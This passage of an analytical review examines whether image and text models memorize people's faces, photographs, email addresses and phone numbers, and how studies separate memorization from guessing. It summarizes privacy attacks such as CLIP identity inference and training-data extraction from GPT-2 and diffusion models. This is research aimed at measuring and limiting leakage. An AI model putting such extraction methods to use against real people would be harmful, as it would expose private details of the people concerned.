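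Templates can contain people. Yarkoni and colleagues guessed that many templates came from online shops that print designs on goods, because the shops' software pastes each new design onto the same photograph of a model. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with short, generic descriptions of 108 kinds of product, then traced the results to shop pages by reverse image search and by eye. Stable Diffusion reproduced at least one template for 43 of the 108 kinds. Some of these templates showed real people, and the researchers could identify one of these people by name.

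No prompt named or described these people, so the prompts gave no clue to their appearance in the way that a name can give a clue to an email address. The researchers also asked 70 volunteers to compare source photographs with two outputs of the same prompt, one that the researchers had labelled a copy and one chosen at random. The volunteers largely agreed with the labels. This supports the researchers' judgment of what counts as a copy, but because they chose the pairs themselves, it doesn't show how often people from the training photographs appear in outputs.

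Ordinary users may get such copies. Yarkoni and colleagues ran 35 short prompts from real users, all containing the same product terms, through their own pipeline. Fifteen of the prompts produced template copies.

Newer models copy less on these prompts but still copy something. Yarkoni and colleagues found weaker traces in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the photograph but still showed a person in the same pose. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports a test of Stable Diffusion 3 on 500 prompts that had triggered copies in its predecessors. Only 32 gave an SSCD similarity score above 0.30, a looser threshold than the usual 0.5.

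This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion 3 no longer reproduces most of the pictures that earlier models copied. It is much weaker evidence that the model copies little overall, because the 500 prompts came from searches of those earlier models, which had different training data. A fair test would start from the most repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion 3's own training data, as Nasr and colleagues did for version 1.

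Image autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, much as a text model adds words. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) describes giving such models the first pieces of a training image and comparing the completed picture with the original. Two different models completed the same five images almost identically, and the attack needed far less computation than extraction from diffusion models. Because the first pieces come from the original, the comparison should cover only the part that the model filled in.

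### What a failed search leaves open

The number of copies an extraction study finds is a lower bound on the number the model can produce. Nasr and colleagues tried the captions of about 0.2% of Stable Diffusion's training images. They also counted a copy only if at least 10 of 500 outputs matched, which can miss rarer copies. If a caption produces a copy of a photograph in one output in 100, 500 outputs would contain five copies on average, and the chance of getting at least ten would be only about 3%. Someone who entered that caption 300 times would still have a 95% chance of seeing the photograph. Yarkoni and colleagues found copies that appeared just once.

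A search can also miss copied images by looking for the wrong picture. Majhi and Bagchi checked whether the outputs of Stable Diffusion 2 matched the specific source image for each prompt, and they certified none of 164. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image on the list. When they grouped the images by template and checked whether each prompt reproduced any of them, 189 of 197 prompts passed.

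The same caution applies when an audit finds nothing after a developer adds a safeguard. Majhi and Bagchi applied a countermeasure that adjusts the prompt's embedding, and their audit no longer certified any of the 36 images it had certified before. Their audit is based on the typical output for each prompt, and the rule that checks for any single output above 0.5 still flagged 21 images.

Even an exhaustive search for near copies would miss some memorized people. Pixel distances change when an image shifts, so Webster had to leave out obvious copies that differed only by a slight change in crop or a small distortion. Some outputs that Yarkoni and colleagues examined combined a tattoo from one photograph with the hair from another. Volunteers could recognize the parts, but similarity scores for the whole picture did not reflect them. The generated picture of Obama would also pass as original,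 because it resembled no single training photograph.

Single-image experiments suggest that a model normally learns to draw a person before it can reproduce the photograph. In *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026), researchers trained FLUX.2, a recent image model, to memorize individual images and tracked what it could draw as training went on. The subject's identity and pose appeared before the exact look of the photograph. A developer who stopped training between those two stages could have a model that draws the photographed person but passes every test for near copies.

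## Does a model know the face that belongs to a name?

The easiest way to find out whether an image model can draw a person is to put their name in a prompt. The model will nearly always produce a face, either one it learned from captioned pictures of the person or one it invented to suit the name (identity fabrication). Someone who doesn't know what the person looks like cannot tell from a single picture whether the face was learned or invented. Comparing the picture with a photograph of the person helps, but an invented face can also resemble the photograph, depending on how much one can guess about the person from the name.

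### What a name gives away

*Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT models given only the usernames and display names of 263 X users got the users' sex right 94% of the time. Their age estimates were off by about 10 years on average, and the models got every attribute right for only 23% of the users.

An image model has to fill in the rest of the face and may use a stereotype. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothing. The model's picture for the name of a bearded man from the region could therefore look something like him, but it would look equally like many other men.

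A name seems to give little information about a face beyond the person's sex, age and ethnicity. Zwebner, Sellier and colleagues reported in *We look like our names* that both people and a computer could match names to strangers' faces better than chance. PsyPost (2017) gives the computer's accuracy as 54% to 64% on more than 94,000 faces, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Do We Look Like Our Siblings' Names?*, Verheyen, Van den Berckt and Heyman (2026) repeated the test with people under tighter controls. They showed 80 Belgian students the ID pictures of other Belgian students of the same ethnicity and about the same age, each with two names of similar length. The students picked the true name about 52% of the time, with a margin of error from 48% to 56%. A small effect is still possible, but a baseline that matches people by sex, age and ethnicity should remove most of the resemblance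 that a name alone produces.

### Two signs of a learned face

Alper and colleagues looked for a way to detect faces a model has learned without using a photograph of the person. Such a method would help people who don't want to upload their own picture and auditors who have no pictures to compare with.

The NAMESAKES dataset contains 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia, each with a photograph. It samples evenly across levels of fame, measured by page views, so it includes both Shakira and people whom few readers look up. It pairs each name with an altered one, in which each part is replaced by the most similarly spelled name that starts with the same letter. "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes", and "Diana Ross" became "Dyana Rossi". None of the altered names belongs to anyone in the list of about 190,000 Wikipedia biographies used to check them.

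For every name, they generated four pictures and turned the faces into embeddings e₁ to e₄ with the face matcher ArcFace. The reference similarity is the average similarity between these faces and the real photograph, whose embedding is g:

s = (1/k) Σᵢ eᵢ · g

Here k is the number of pictures. This score serves as the researchers' measure of memorization, and the two probes try to predict it without using g. The first probe, dispersion, measures how much the pictures for one name differ from their average, ē:

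δ = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

A model that has learned a face should draw it every time, so δ should be low. Because each embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to δ = (1 − 1/k)(1 − r), where k is the number of pictures and r is the average similarity between pairs of them. With four pictures, δ is 0 if all the faces are identical and 0.75 if they are unrelated.

The second probe, centroid similarity, compares names with one another. It rescales the average embedding of each name to a length of 1, which gives ê, and finds the closest average ê′ among all the other names:

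c = max over other names of ê · ê′

If the model hasn't learned a face for either of two names that suggest similar people, it should draw much the same generic face for both, so c should be high. If it has learned a person's face, it should draw that face only for that person's name, so c should be low. Every name also starts from the same four sets of random noise, which makes generic faces more likely to match.

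### How well the probes work

The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the reference similarity from the two probes, and a classifier to tell real names from altered ones. They tested both on names not used in the fitting. The table shows the share of the variation in reference similarity that the probes explain, and the classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Variation explained | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
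|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth of the names, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, so the probes could not distinguish these names from invented ones. A sound test should give this result, since the models probably never learned these people's faces.

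The weaker results have at least two causes. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are distilled models, trained to reproduce a slower model's pictures in very few steps, and their pictures vary less. If a model draws similar faces every time, whoever the prompt names, dispersion reveals little. Dispersion alone explained 55% of the variation for SDXL-Base but only 14% for Flux1-Schnell. The Flux models also draw fewer celebrities correctly. Users have speculated that Flux's developers removed names from the training captions, which would leave less for the probes to detect.

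The target is also imperfect. Alper and colleagues had at least nine people rate how similar an SDXL-Base picture of each of 100 celebrities was to the real photograph. The ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the reference similarity, which therefore accounts for roughly a third of their variation. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino ones, 0.44 for Black ones and 0.36 for Asian ones. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. If the researchers divided the celebrities evenly, each ethnic group had only about 25 people, so the exact differences are uncertain. Their direction fits the known weakness of face matchers on some groups.

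### When an invented face looks consistent

The classifier's errors matter more to an ordinary person than its average performance. The precision and recall that Alper and colleagues report for SDXL-Base imply that it labels about 15% of the altered names as real. Suppose an auditor ran it on the names of 10,000 private people, and the model had learned the faces of ten of them. Even if the classifier flagged all ten, it would also flag about 1,500 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more learned faces. The researchers advise against relying on the method alone.

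Pictures generated for the same unknown name are already quite alike. On SDXL-Base, the altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.23 between two pictures for the same name. This is just above Boddeti and colleagues' ArcFace threshold of 0.2125, so if the two versions of ArcFace give comparable scores, a typical pair of invented faces would count as the same person.

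Stereotypes could make this worse. If a model draws every man with an Arabic name the same way, dispersion will be low for all of them. The second probe should reveal the mistake, because the average faces for these names would also be close to one another, but only if the comparison set contains enough similar names. NAMESAKES has 938 White people, 73 Black people and three Indigenous people, so an invented face for an Indigenous name may look distinctive just because the set has few others like it.

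The altered names are not perfect controls either. Many have odd spellings, such as "Davud Mickley Evins". The SDXL models drew no detectable face in about 6% of the pictures for altered names, against under 2% for real names. The researchers excluded those pictures, but the remaining ones may still differ for reasons unrelated to memory. The researchers also tested 100 names made by shuffling real first names and surnames. These had a dispersion of 0.55, slightly below the 0.58 for altered names. By this measure, ordinary-sounding names are a little closer to learned ones, so a classifier tested against them would probably do somewhat worse.

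### Whose face is it?

Even when a probe correctly detects memorization, it shows only that the model has learned some face for the name. Alper and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan, who could be the basketball player or a well-known machine-learning researcher. The probes would detect a learned face, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it was his. Probes can also miss a face the model has learned. A model may have learned a woman's face from pictures captioned with her job or username, but draw a generic stranger when a prompt contains her legal name.

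A photograph settles whose face it is only if the likeness exceeds what the name would produce anyway. The reference similarity makes no allowance for this. A woman with a Korean name will probably get a picture of a Korean woman, and a matcher that is bad at telling Korean women apart will score it higher against her photograph than a Norwegian man's invented face would score against his. A fairer measure would subtract a baseline:

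excess likeness = similarity to the person's photograph − average similarity to photographs of strangers of the same sex, age and ethnicity

If the model invented the face, the excess should average close to zero in every group. NAMESAKES contains enough photographs to compute the excess for White men, but would need more for many other groups.

### How many pictures does a model need?

People with Wikipedia pages have far more pictures on the web than private people, so results for public figures don't apply directly to private people. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images of a person Stable Diffusion needs before it can draw that person on request. They call this number the imitation threshold.

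Training a separate model for every possible number of pictures of a person would have cost millions of dollars, so the study compared 400 celebrities and 400 politicians who appear in the training data at very different rates. The researchers searched the captions for each name and used a face matcher to check whether the person was in the picture. On average, only 60% of the images showed the right person. The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, compared them with the training images, sorted the people by their number of training images and looked for where the similarity score jumped.

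| Model | Images needed, politicians | Images needed, celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 369 | 527 |

Politicians may need fewer training images than celebrities because they have about twice as many that show them alone. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images but is alone in only six, and the model draws her badly. A model may therefore not know a famous person's face. *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023) started with about 1,500 celebrity names and kept only the 691 that Stable Diffusion drew well enough.

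Scores were close to 0 for people with few images and reached about 0.5 for the best-known people. This suggests that resemblance due to sex and ethnicity alone adds little to the average score with this matcher, at least for celebrities. Verma and colleagues also had 15 people rate pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores. The correlation in the NAMESAKES study was only 0.56, probably in part because averaging over many pictures, as Verma and colleagues did, removes noise.

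The apparent exceptions were mostly people who also appear under another name. Thandiwe Newton appears in 172 images under that name, yet her score was 0.26, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. She appears in 12,177 more images as "Thandie Newton", and the model's text encoder treats the two spellings as nearly the same. This creates another problem for the altered names in NAMESAKES, because "Kathie Holes" might sometimes produce Katie Holmes's face. The test would then count the classifier's correct detection of a learned face as an error, which would make the probes look worse than they are.

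Most private people have far fewer than 200 captioned pictures online, so a model like Stable Diffusion probably invents a face for their names. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models cannot imitate anyone with fewer than 200 images. Their method doesn't support a limit that firm, because they looked for the point where the average score rises, assumed that different people are equally easy to learn, and tested only three versions of one model. A model can also produce a near copy of a single photograph that many websites publish under the same name.

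### Picking one name out of a thousand

Some models can recognize a face without being able to draw it. CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, gives a high score to a picture and a text that belong together. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, used this to test whether someone was in its training data. They call the test an identity inference attack, and it works as follows:

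1. Collect up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the right one.
2. Put each name into a phrase such as "a photo of X", and let CLIP pick the best-fitting name for each photograph.
3. Take the name it picks most often as its answer for that phrase.
4. Repeat with 21 different phrases, and conclude that the person was in the training data if the answer is right for at least one.

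The main experiment used a collection of 2.8 million captioned images whose makers had removed the names from the captions. The researchers chose 200 actors who rarely appeared in it, then added named pictures of 100 of them and none of the other 100, a kind of control that most studies of generated faces lack. They trained 18 CLIP models, with between 1 and 75 pictures per added actor.

When the training data included 75 pictures of each added actor, the attack identified more than 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the actors left out. A correct answer was therefore at least 50 times as likely for an actor in the training data as for one outside it. With 10 pictures of each, the attack identified about two thirds of the added actors. With one picture, it identified 25% in one type of model. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, a correct answer would then be about 14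 times as likely for an actor in the training data.

The researchers also attacked larger CLIP models trained on 400 million images. They identified about three in five of the people named in 25 to 50 captions, far fewer captions than Stable Diffusion needs to draw someone. Recognizing a face is easier than producing it, so a person may be exposed through recognition even if they appear too rarely in the data for a model to draw them. But the control group had only eight people, because all 507 actors in the main list turned out to be in the data, as did 10 of the 18 European celebrities checked afterward. The attack flagged none of the eight, which would not be surprising even if the true false alarm rate were as high as 30%.

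### Is the chance really one in a thousand?

Hintersdorf and colleagues put the probability of guessing the right name for one photograph at 1 in 1,000, and for all k photographs at (1/1,000)ᵏ, which would make a false alarm practically impossible with 30 photographs. This formula treats the guesses as independent, but the photographs all show the same person. If CLIP matches one picture of a woman to "Linda", it will probably do the same for most of her pictures. In the extreme case where every photograph gets the same answer, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000 per phrase, however many photographs the attacker has, and up to 2.1% over 21 phrases. The measured false alarm rate of under 1.8% is compatible with this, but even one or two false alarms among 100 people would be extremely unlikely under the formula.

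CLIP can also narrow down the names without having memorized the person. It can distinguish men from women in photographs, which rules out about half the names. The researchers recommend candidate names that are culturally similar to the real one, but they built their own list from the most popular American first names and surnames. If a photograph shows an East Asian woman and only three of the 1,000 names suit her, a model that was not trained on photographs of her has about a one in three chance of being right. The list gives the model a cue, as a name in a prompt can when a text model guesses an email address. An attacker could fix this by using only names that fit the person's sex, age and ethnicity, and by running the same list on people known to be outside the training data.

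A longer list would also help, because a correct answer is much harder to explain as a guess when thousands of the names suit the face. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) adapts an earlier attack of this kind to pick a person's name from a very large set, given only pictures of the person. The same method would let a stranger find out who is in a photograph, so a version that gives stronger evidence of memorization could also do more harm.

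### Testing CLIP with names alone

The attack requires people to submit their photographs to the model they distrust. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) proposes a version that needs only text. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method called UMID. UMID starts with random noise and adjusts the image until CLIP gives it a high score for the name. After many runs, it measures how well the resulting images fit the name and how much they differ from one another, using the same formula as the dispersion probe. It then compares these numbers with those for 100 gibberish strings and flags names that stand out.

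Gibberish is a poor substitute for an unknown person's name, because real names are made of parts that CLIP has seen many times. Cheng and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they replaced the gibberish with invented but plausible names such as "Karinix", accuracy fell by only about 1.5 percentage points. They also trained their own models on 100 celebrities and tested the method on 100 others left out of training.

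UMID was right more than 90% of the time on CLIP models with a ResNet, an older kind of image network, but 68% to 69% of the time on those with a vision transformer, the kind in all the larger models that Hintersdorf and colleagues attacked. Cheng and colleagues report that UMID beat the original attack, but they gave that attack only three photographs per person instead of 30, and it found about 40% of the people in the training data. With 30, it had found more than 95% of people who each had 75 pictures in the training data.

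The precision and recall figures also imply that UMID flagged about 15% of the people left out of the training data for a ResNet model, and about 26% for a vision transformer. In a separate test where only 10% of the people were in the training data, the researchers report a false alarm rate of 3.2% at a setting that detects 90% of the people who were. If the 26% rate applied to a widely used model, about one in four people whose pictures were not in its training data would be told wrongly that they were.

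## Is a name, address or phone number in a text model's output recalled or guessed?

A text model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a phone number or email address is only a few tokens long. The model may produce a real phone number because it memorized it from a web page, or because it wrote digits in the usual format that happened to belong to somebody. Phone numbers can be compared exactly, without the similarity threshold needed for faces. An exact match can still be a coincidence, and how often it is depends on how many real phone numbers exist and how much of the number the prompt already contains.

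### Contact details in GPT-2's output

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages and searched them for copies of its training text. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 GB of text from the web.

GPT-2's own probabilities were a poor guide to whether a passage was copied, because any good text model gives a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 or to a repeated phrase. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2 with a second predictor, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or a file-compression program. A passage that GPT-2 predicts well and the second predictor predicts badly is more likely to be a copy. When GPT-2 continued a few words of web text, 67% of the candidates picked with the compression program were copies, against 39% of those picked by GPT-2's probabilities alone.

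The researchers selected 1,800 candidates and searched for each on Google. OpenAI then checked the candidates against its unpublished training data and confirmed that 604 were copies. Of these, 46 named individual people, not counting news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals.

One GPT-2 passage gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. A random guess at the ten-digit phone number alone would be right about once in 10 billion attempts, so coincidence can't explain the match. The 604 copies found among the 1,800 candidates don't show how often GPT-2 reveals such details, though, because the researchers picked candidates that looked memorized.

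Carlini and colleagues focused mainly on rare text. They call a string "k-eidetic memorized" if the model can produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. GPT-2 completes a San Francisco street address with the correct postcode, but this reveals no private information because many pages contain that postcode. A rare string can still be easy to guess, such as an email address that follows a company's naming convention.

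### Ranking a planted secret

Two years earlier, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, had proposed a measure with chance built in. The tester invents a random secret, called a canary, and adds it to the training text. After training, the tester lists every secret of the same form that could have been planted, in order of the probability the model gives it, and finds the canary's rank. Its exposure is:

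exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary of nine random digits has a billion possible values, so its exposure can be at most log₂ of a billion, or about 30. Because the digits are random, a canary the model never saw is equally likely to have any rank, and the probability that its exposure is x or more is 1 in 2ˣ.

| Rank among a billion | Exposure | Probability of ranking this high without memorization |
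|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 1 billion |

When the researchers planted such a number in a small collection of financial news, the model ranked it first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

Exposure detects memorization that ordinary use would never reveal. A secret ranked 1,000th is very unlikely to appear in the output, but the model has clearly learned something about it. This is why *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still compares the probability of a planted code with those of other codes instead of relying only on what the model writes.

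Google applied the test to Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. It planted phrases of random words among about a billion training sequences, repeating each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest phrases showed no measurable exposure. Those planted 10,000 times had an exposure of about 10, meaning the model was roughly 1,000 times as likely to write them as other random phrases, but they were still far from appearing as suggestions.

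Carlini and colleagues also measured the exposure of secrets that nobody had planted. US regulators published the emails of the energy company Enron after its collapse, and some of them contain credit card and social security numbers. Carlini and colleagues trained a separate small model on each of several senders' emails. Ten such numbers had exposures between 10 and 52, and they could extract three of them from the models.

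The probabilities in the table don't carry over exactly to such numbers, because nobody drew them at random. Suppose a woman has a ten-digit phone number in a city with a single area code, and a model that never saw her number ranks all the numbers with that area code above all others. Her number will typically rank about 5 millionth out of 10 billion, an exposure of 11. A random canary would reach 11 only about once in 2,000 tries, but the model has learned only her city's area code. Ranking her number only against others with the same area code brings the typical exposure back to 1. As *Unmasking the Secret Code* points out, exposure values depend on the set of candidates.

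### Completing, linking and listing

Canary tests require the cooperation of whoever trains the model. Outsiders have to use details already in the training data, and they have tested for memorization of those details in three ways. Each test has a different reason why a model could answer correctly without memorization.

| Test | What the tester gives the model | How a correct answer can arise without memorization |
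|---|---|---|
| Completing a passage | The text that came just before the detail in the training data | The text already contains most of the detail |
| Linking a detail to a name | The person's name | The detail follows a naming convention |
| Listing details | A general request, with no name | A made-up detail belongs to somebody by chance |

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on the email addresses of 3,238 people in the Enron emails, which were part of the training data. They left out Enron's own addresses because these consist of the employee's first and last names, so anyone could guess them.

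The largest model completed 8.8% of the email addresses correctly when given the 200 tokens before each one. When given only the owner's name, it was right 1.24% of the time with the best of four prompts and at most 0.03% with the others. The best prompt imitated the header of a forwarded email, so it probably worked because it resembled the training text. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models memorize many addresses but are bad at connecting them with their owners.

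As a control, Huang and colleagues tested the same number of addresses that did not appear in the training data, and the best name-only prompt got 0.19% of them right. At that rate, guessing would account for about 6 of the 40 correct answers in the main test. The other 34 or so are good evidence of memorization, although the control does not identify which ones they are. They report no such control for the 8.8%. The preceding text may have contained the owner's name, and only 42 of those 285 addresses broke the standard naming patterns, so the model could have guessed some of the rest.

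The model's accuracy at giving people's email addresses rose to 37% when the prompt also contained five other people's addresses at the same domain. A simple rule that guessed addresses from the pattern of those examples got 47% right with no earlier data on the people, so the 37% is not evidence that the model remembered them.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) focused on getting models to list personal details. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of health clinics, then let the models write freely and counted how many personal details from that text appeared. A model fine-tuned on the court cases produced 23% of the personal details in them, and 30% of the details it produced were also in the cases.

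To exclude details the model could already produce, Lukas and colleagues left out every detail that the public GPT-2 had generated in a sample of 13 million tokens. This removes famous people, but not chance matches among names that the public GPT-2 seldom writes. A model trained on thousands of European human rights cases will write many Turkish and Polish names, and the common ones will match somebody in the files. The researchers had set aside half of each collection as validation data. Counting matches with people who appear only in that half would have shown how many matches to expect from guessing.

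The missing control matters most for the models that Lukas and colleagues trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can learn from any one record. These models still produced about 3% of the details in the court cases, and only about 3% of the details they produced were real. Both figures hardly changed with the size of the model. Some of the real details, which Lukas and colleagues treat as leakage that the protection failed to stop, may be names that any model familiar with such cases would write.

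### How much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues, whose finding about guessable Gmail addresses came up at the start, tried to measure how much of a detail the prompt already contains. Their measure of overlap is:

overlap = longest run of characters that the prompt and the detail share ÷ length of the detail

For phone numbers, only digits count. For email addresses, the part before the @ and the domain each get a score, and the overlap is their average, weighted by length.

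Suppose Jane Doe's address is her name followed by @gmail.com, and a prompt contains her name and the word "email". All seven letters of "janedoe" are in the prompt, so that part scores 1. "Gmail" shares four of its five letters with "email", so it scores 0.8. Weighted by length, the overlap is (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 12, or 0.92. The word "email" raises the score, and Luo and colleagues suspect that it also makes the models more likely to produce Gmail addresses.

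They count how often a model is right when the overlap is below a chosen limit, and call the correct answers that remain at a low limit "cue-resistant memorization". They tested three models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 49,000 people whose details appear in mC4, the public web collection the models were trained on. The pages were in 32 languages.

The 13-billion model completed 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers correctly from the preceding text. The overlap averaged 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for the others, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. Many of the phone numbers came just after a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two. When the overlap was limited to 0.5, the rate of correct answers fell to nearly zero in every language.

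Results for names alone were even lower. The same model got about 0.06% of email addresses right, and most of those were guessable Gmail addresses. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and each prompt also contained an email address made up partly of the same digits.

The best evidence in the study is a control with 16,826 examples from outside the training data. The models completed these addresses too, and their success rose with the overlap along nearly the same curve as for the training data. If training on somebody's address had made much difference, the training curve would be clearly higher.

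A model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed. If Jane Doe's address appears on 500 web pages, the model has probably memorized it, but it could also have guessed it. A limit on overlap excludes her case because nobody can tell which happened, so the exclusion doesn't show that the model would have guessed the address. Luo and colleagues describe low overlap as a necessary condition for a valid claim of memorization. That is sensible for anyone making such a claim, but it cannot support their broader conclusion that memorization is rare. The control does support that conclusion on average, for these models.

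The rate does not fall to zero, either. The 13-billion model completed an English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20 and a Swedish one with an overlap of 0.33. Both were probably memorized, because even if the model had to guess only six digits at random, 49,000 attempts would give about a 5% chance of at least one success. It also completed one Belarusian email address with an overlap of 0, but this is weaker evidence of memorization. If the text gave the name in Cyrillic letters and the address spelled it in Latin ones, the two would share no characters, but the address would still be easy to guess.

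The models are also small and dated. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports much higher rates for the Pythia models, which are of a similar size. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses verbatim when given the preceding text. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The researchers selected the 483 by hand, which may explain part of the gap with the roughly 1% that Luo and colleagues found for email addresses.

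Subramani and colleagues found that memorization increased with model size and training length. Larger and better-trained models are also better at copying a nearby fax number or following a naming convention, so attributing all of the increase to memorization would require a control like Luo and colleagues'.

### What would random digits score?

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to list email addresses and phone numbers without giving any names. Of the roughly 740,000 phone numbers that the largest model listed, 2,074 (0.28%) were in the training data. The researchers regard this share as negligible, although a match without a cue in the prompt might seem to prove memorization.

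Whether a 0.28% match rate indicates memorization depends on how many phone numbers the training data contains. Suppose it contains 3 million of a billion possible numbers. Random digits would then match 0.3% of the time, so 740,000 random numbers would produce about 2,200 matches, and the model would have done no better than chance. If the training data contains only 300,000 numbers, random digits would produce about 220 matches, and the model's total would be about nine times that.

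An auditor could test this by replacing the last four digits of every listed phone number with random ones and counting again how many match real numbers. The altered numbers keep the country and area codes that the model has learned to use, so their match rate shows how often a plausible number is real. If they match almost as often as the originals, the list contains little memorized information.

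Of the three models, the smallest had the highest match rate, 0.77%. Larger models usually memorize more, so this hints that some of the matches were guesses. But the rate is based on 16 matches, so it may mean little.

Chance matches are far more common for names than for phone numbers. A thousand common first names and a thousand common surnames make a million combinations. In a country of 60 million people, each would belong to 60 people on average if everyone's name came from those lists. Almost any ordinary name that a model invents therefore belongs to somebody. A real name in the output does not show that the model memorized a person unless it comes with a correct detail that can't be guessed from the name.

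The general request also produced many addresses that begin with "info" or "service", which belong to offices rather than people. None of the real details in the lists were among those the models had recovered from names or preceding text. Eight membership inference methods did little better than guessing on the two larger models.

### Newer tests with a control group

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn the control into a formal test. They criticize studies that count every reproduced training sequence as memorized, and also those that dismiss such evidence because models can reproduce text they never saw. Their own method works as follows:

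1. Choose sequences that may be memorized, such as the endings of Wikipedia passages from before the model's training ended.
2. Choose similar sequences that the model cannot have seen, such as passages from later entries.
3. Prompt the model in the same way for both groups, and score each sequence by the probability the model gives it.
4. Claim memorization only for a sequence that scores higher than nearly all the controls.

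The test computes p as Majhi and Bagchi did for image generators, but with controls instead of relabellings, so p is roughly the share of controls that score at least as high as the tested sequence. If the test flags only sequences with p at or below 1%, it wrongly flags at most 1% of unseen sequences, provided they are like the controls.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and public training data, on Wikipedia passages from inside and outside that data. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and 1.84% of the others. About a quarter of the matches that looked like memorization were therefore ordinary prediction.

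Ten tokens is roughly the length of a phone number, but the result for encyclopedia text does not carry over directly. The last words of an encyclopedia sentence can often be predicted from the rest, which is usually not true of a phone number's last digits. A test for phone numbers needs controls that are also phone numbers, absent from the training data but found in similar text with equally helpful context. Those are hard to find, because a number on a page published after training ended may have been on other pages for years.

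The number of controls also limits the strength of a claim, since 999 controls can't give a p-value below 1 in 1,000. An auditor who tested 100,000 unseen phone numbers at that threshold would expect about 100 false positives, and would need many more controls to defend any single claim of memorization. A sequence that fails the test may still be memorized, because the prompt may not have elicited it.

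The control also helps keep the effect of a trick prompt from being mistaken for memorization. Models will repeat almost any text on request, and they do so equally well for text that wasn't in their training data, so no sequence stands out in this test. Cooper and colleagues found the same problem with a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given text. It worked for a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a similar remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model was trained.

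*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) has the clearest recent control for personal details. Diffusion language models fill in gaps in a text and do not have to write from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned one with 8 billion parameters, LLaDA, on part of the Enron emails, then tried to recover contact details from that part and from Enron text they had left out. The table shows the results for their most effective way of masking the text.

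| Detail | Recovered from text used in fine-tuning | Recovered from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 6.33% | 0.11% |
| Phone numbers | 4.56% | 0.05% |

The model recovered phone numbers from its fine-tuning text about 90 times as often as from unseen text, and the ratio was at least about 16 for all four ways of masking. Guessing therefore explains very little of the leakage in this experiment. However, the model had just trained on a small collection of emails, which it was far more likely to memorize than a page that occurs once in a huge web collection.

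A model's behaviour before fine-tuning is another possible baseline. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models reveal more personal details even without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers see this as a sign that larger models memorize more, but it could equally reflect better guessing. Subtracting the baseline isolates what the fine-tuning data contributed, but the baseline itself mixes guesses with memorization from earlier training.

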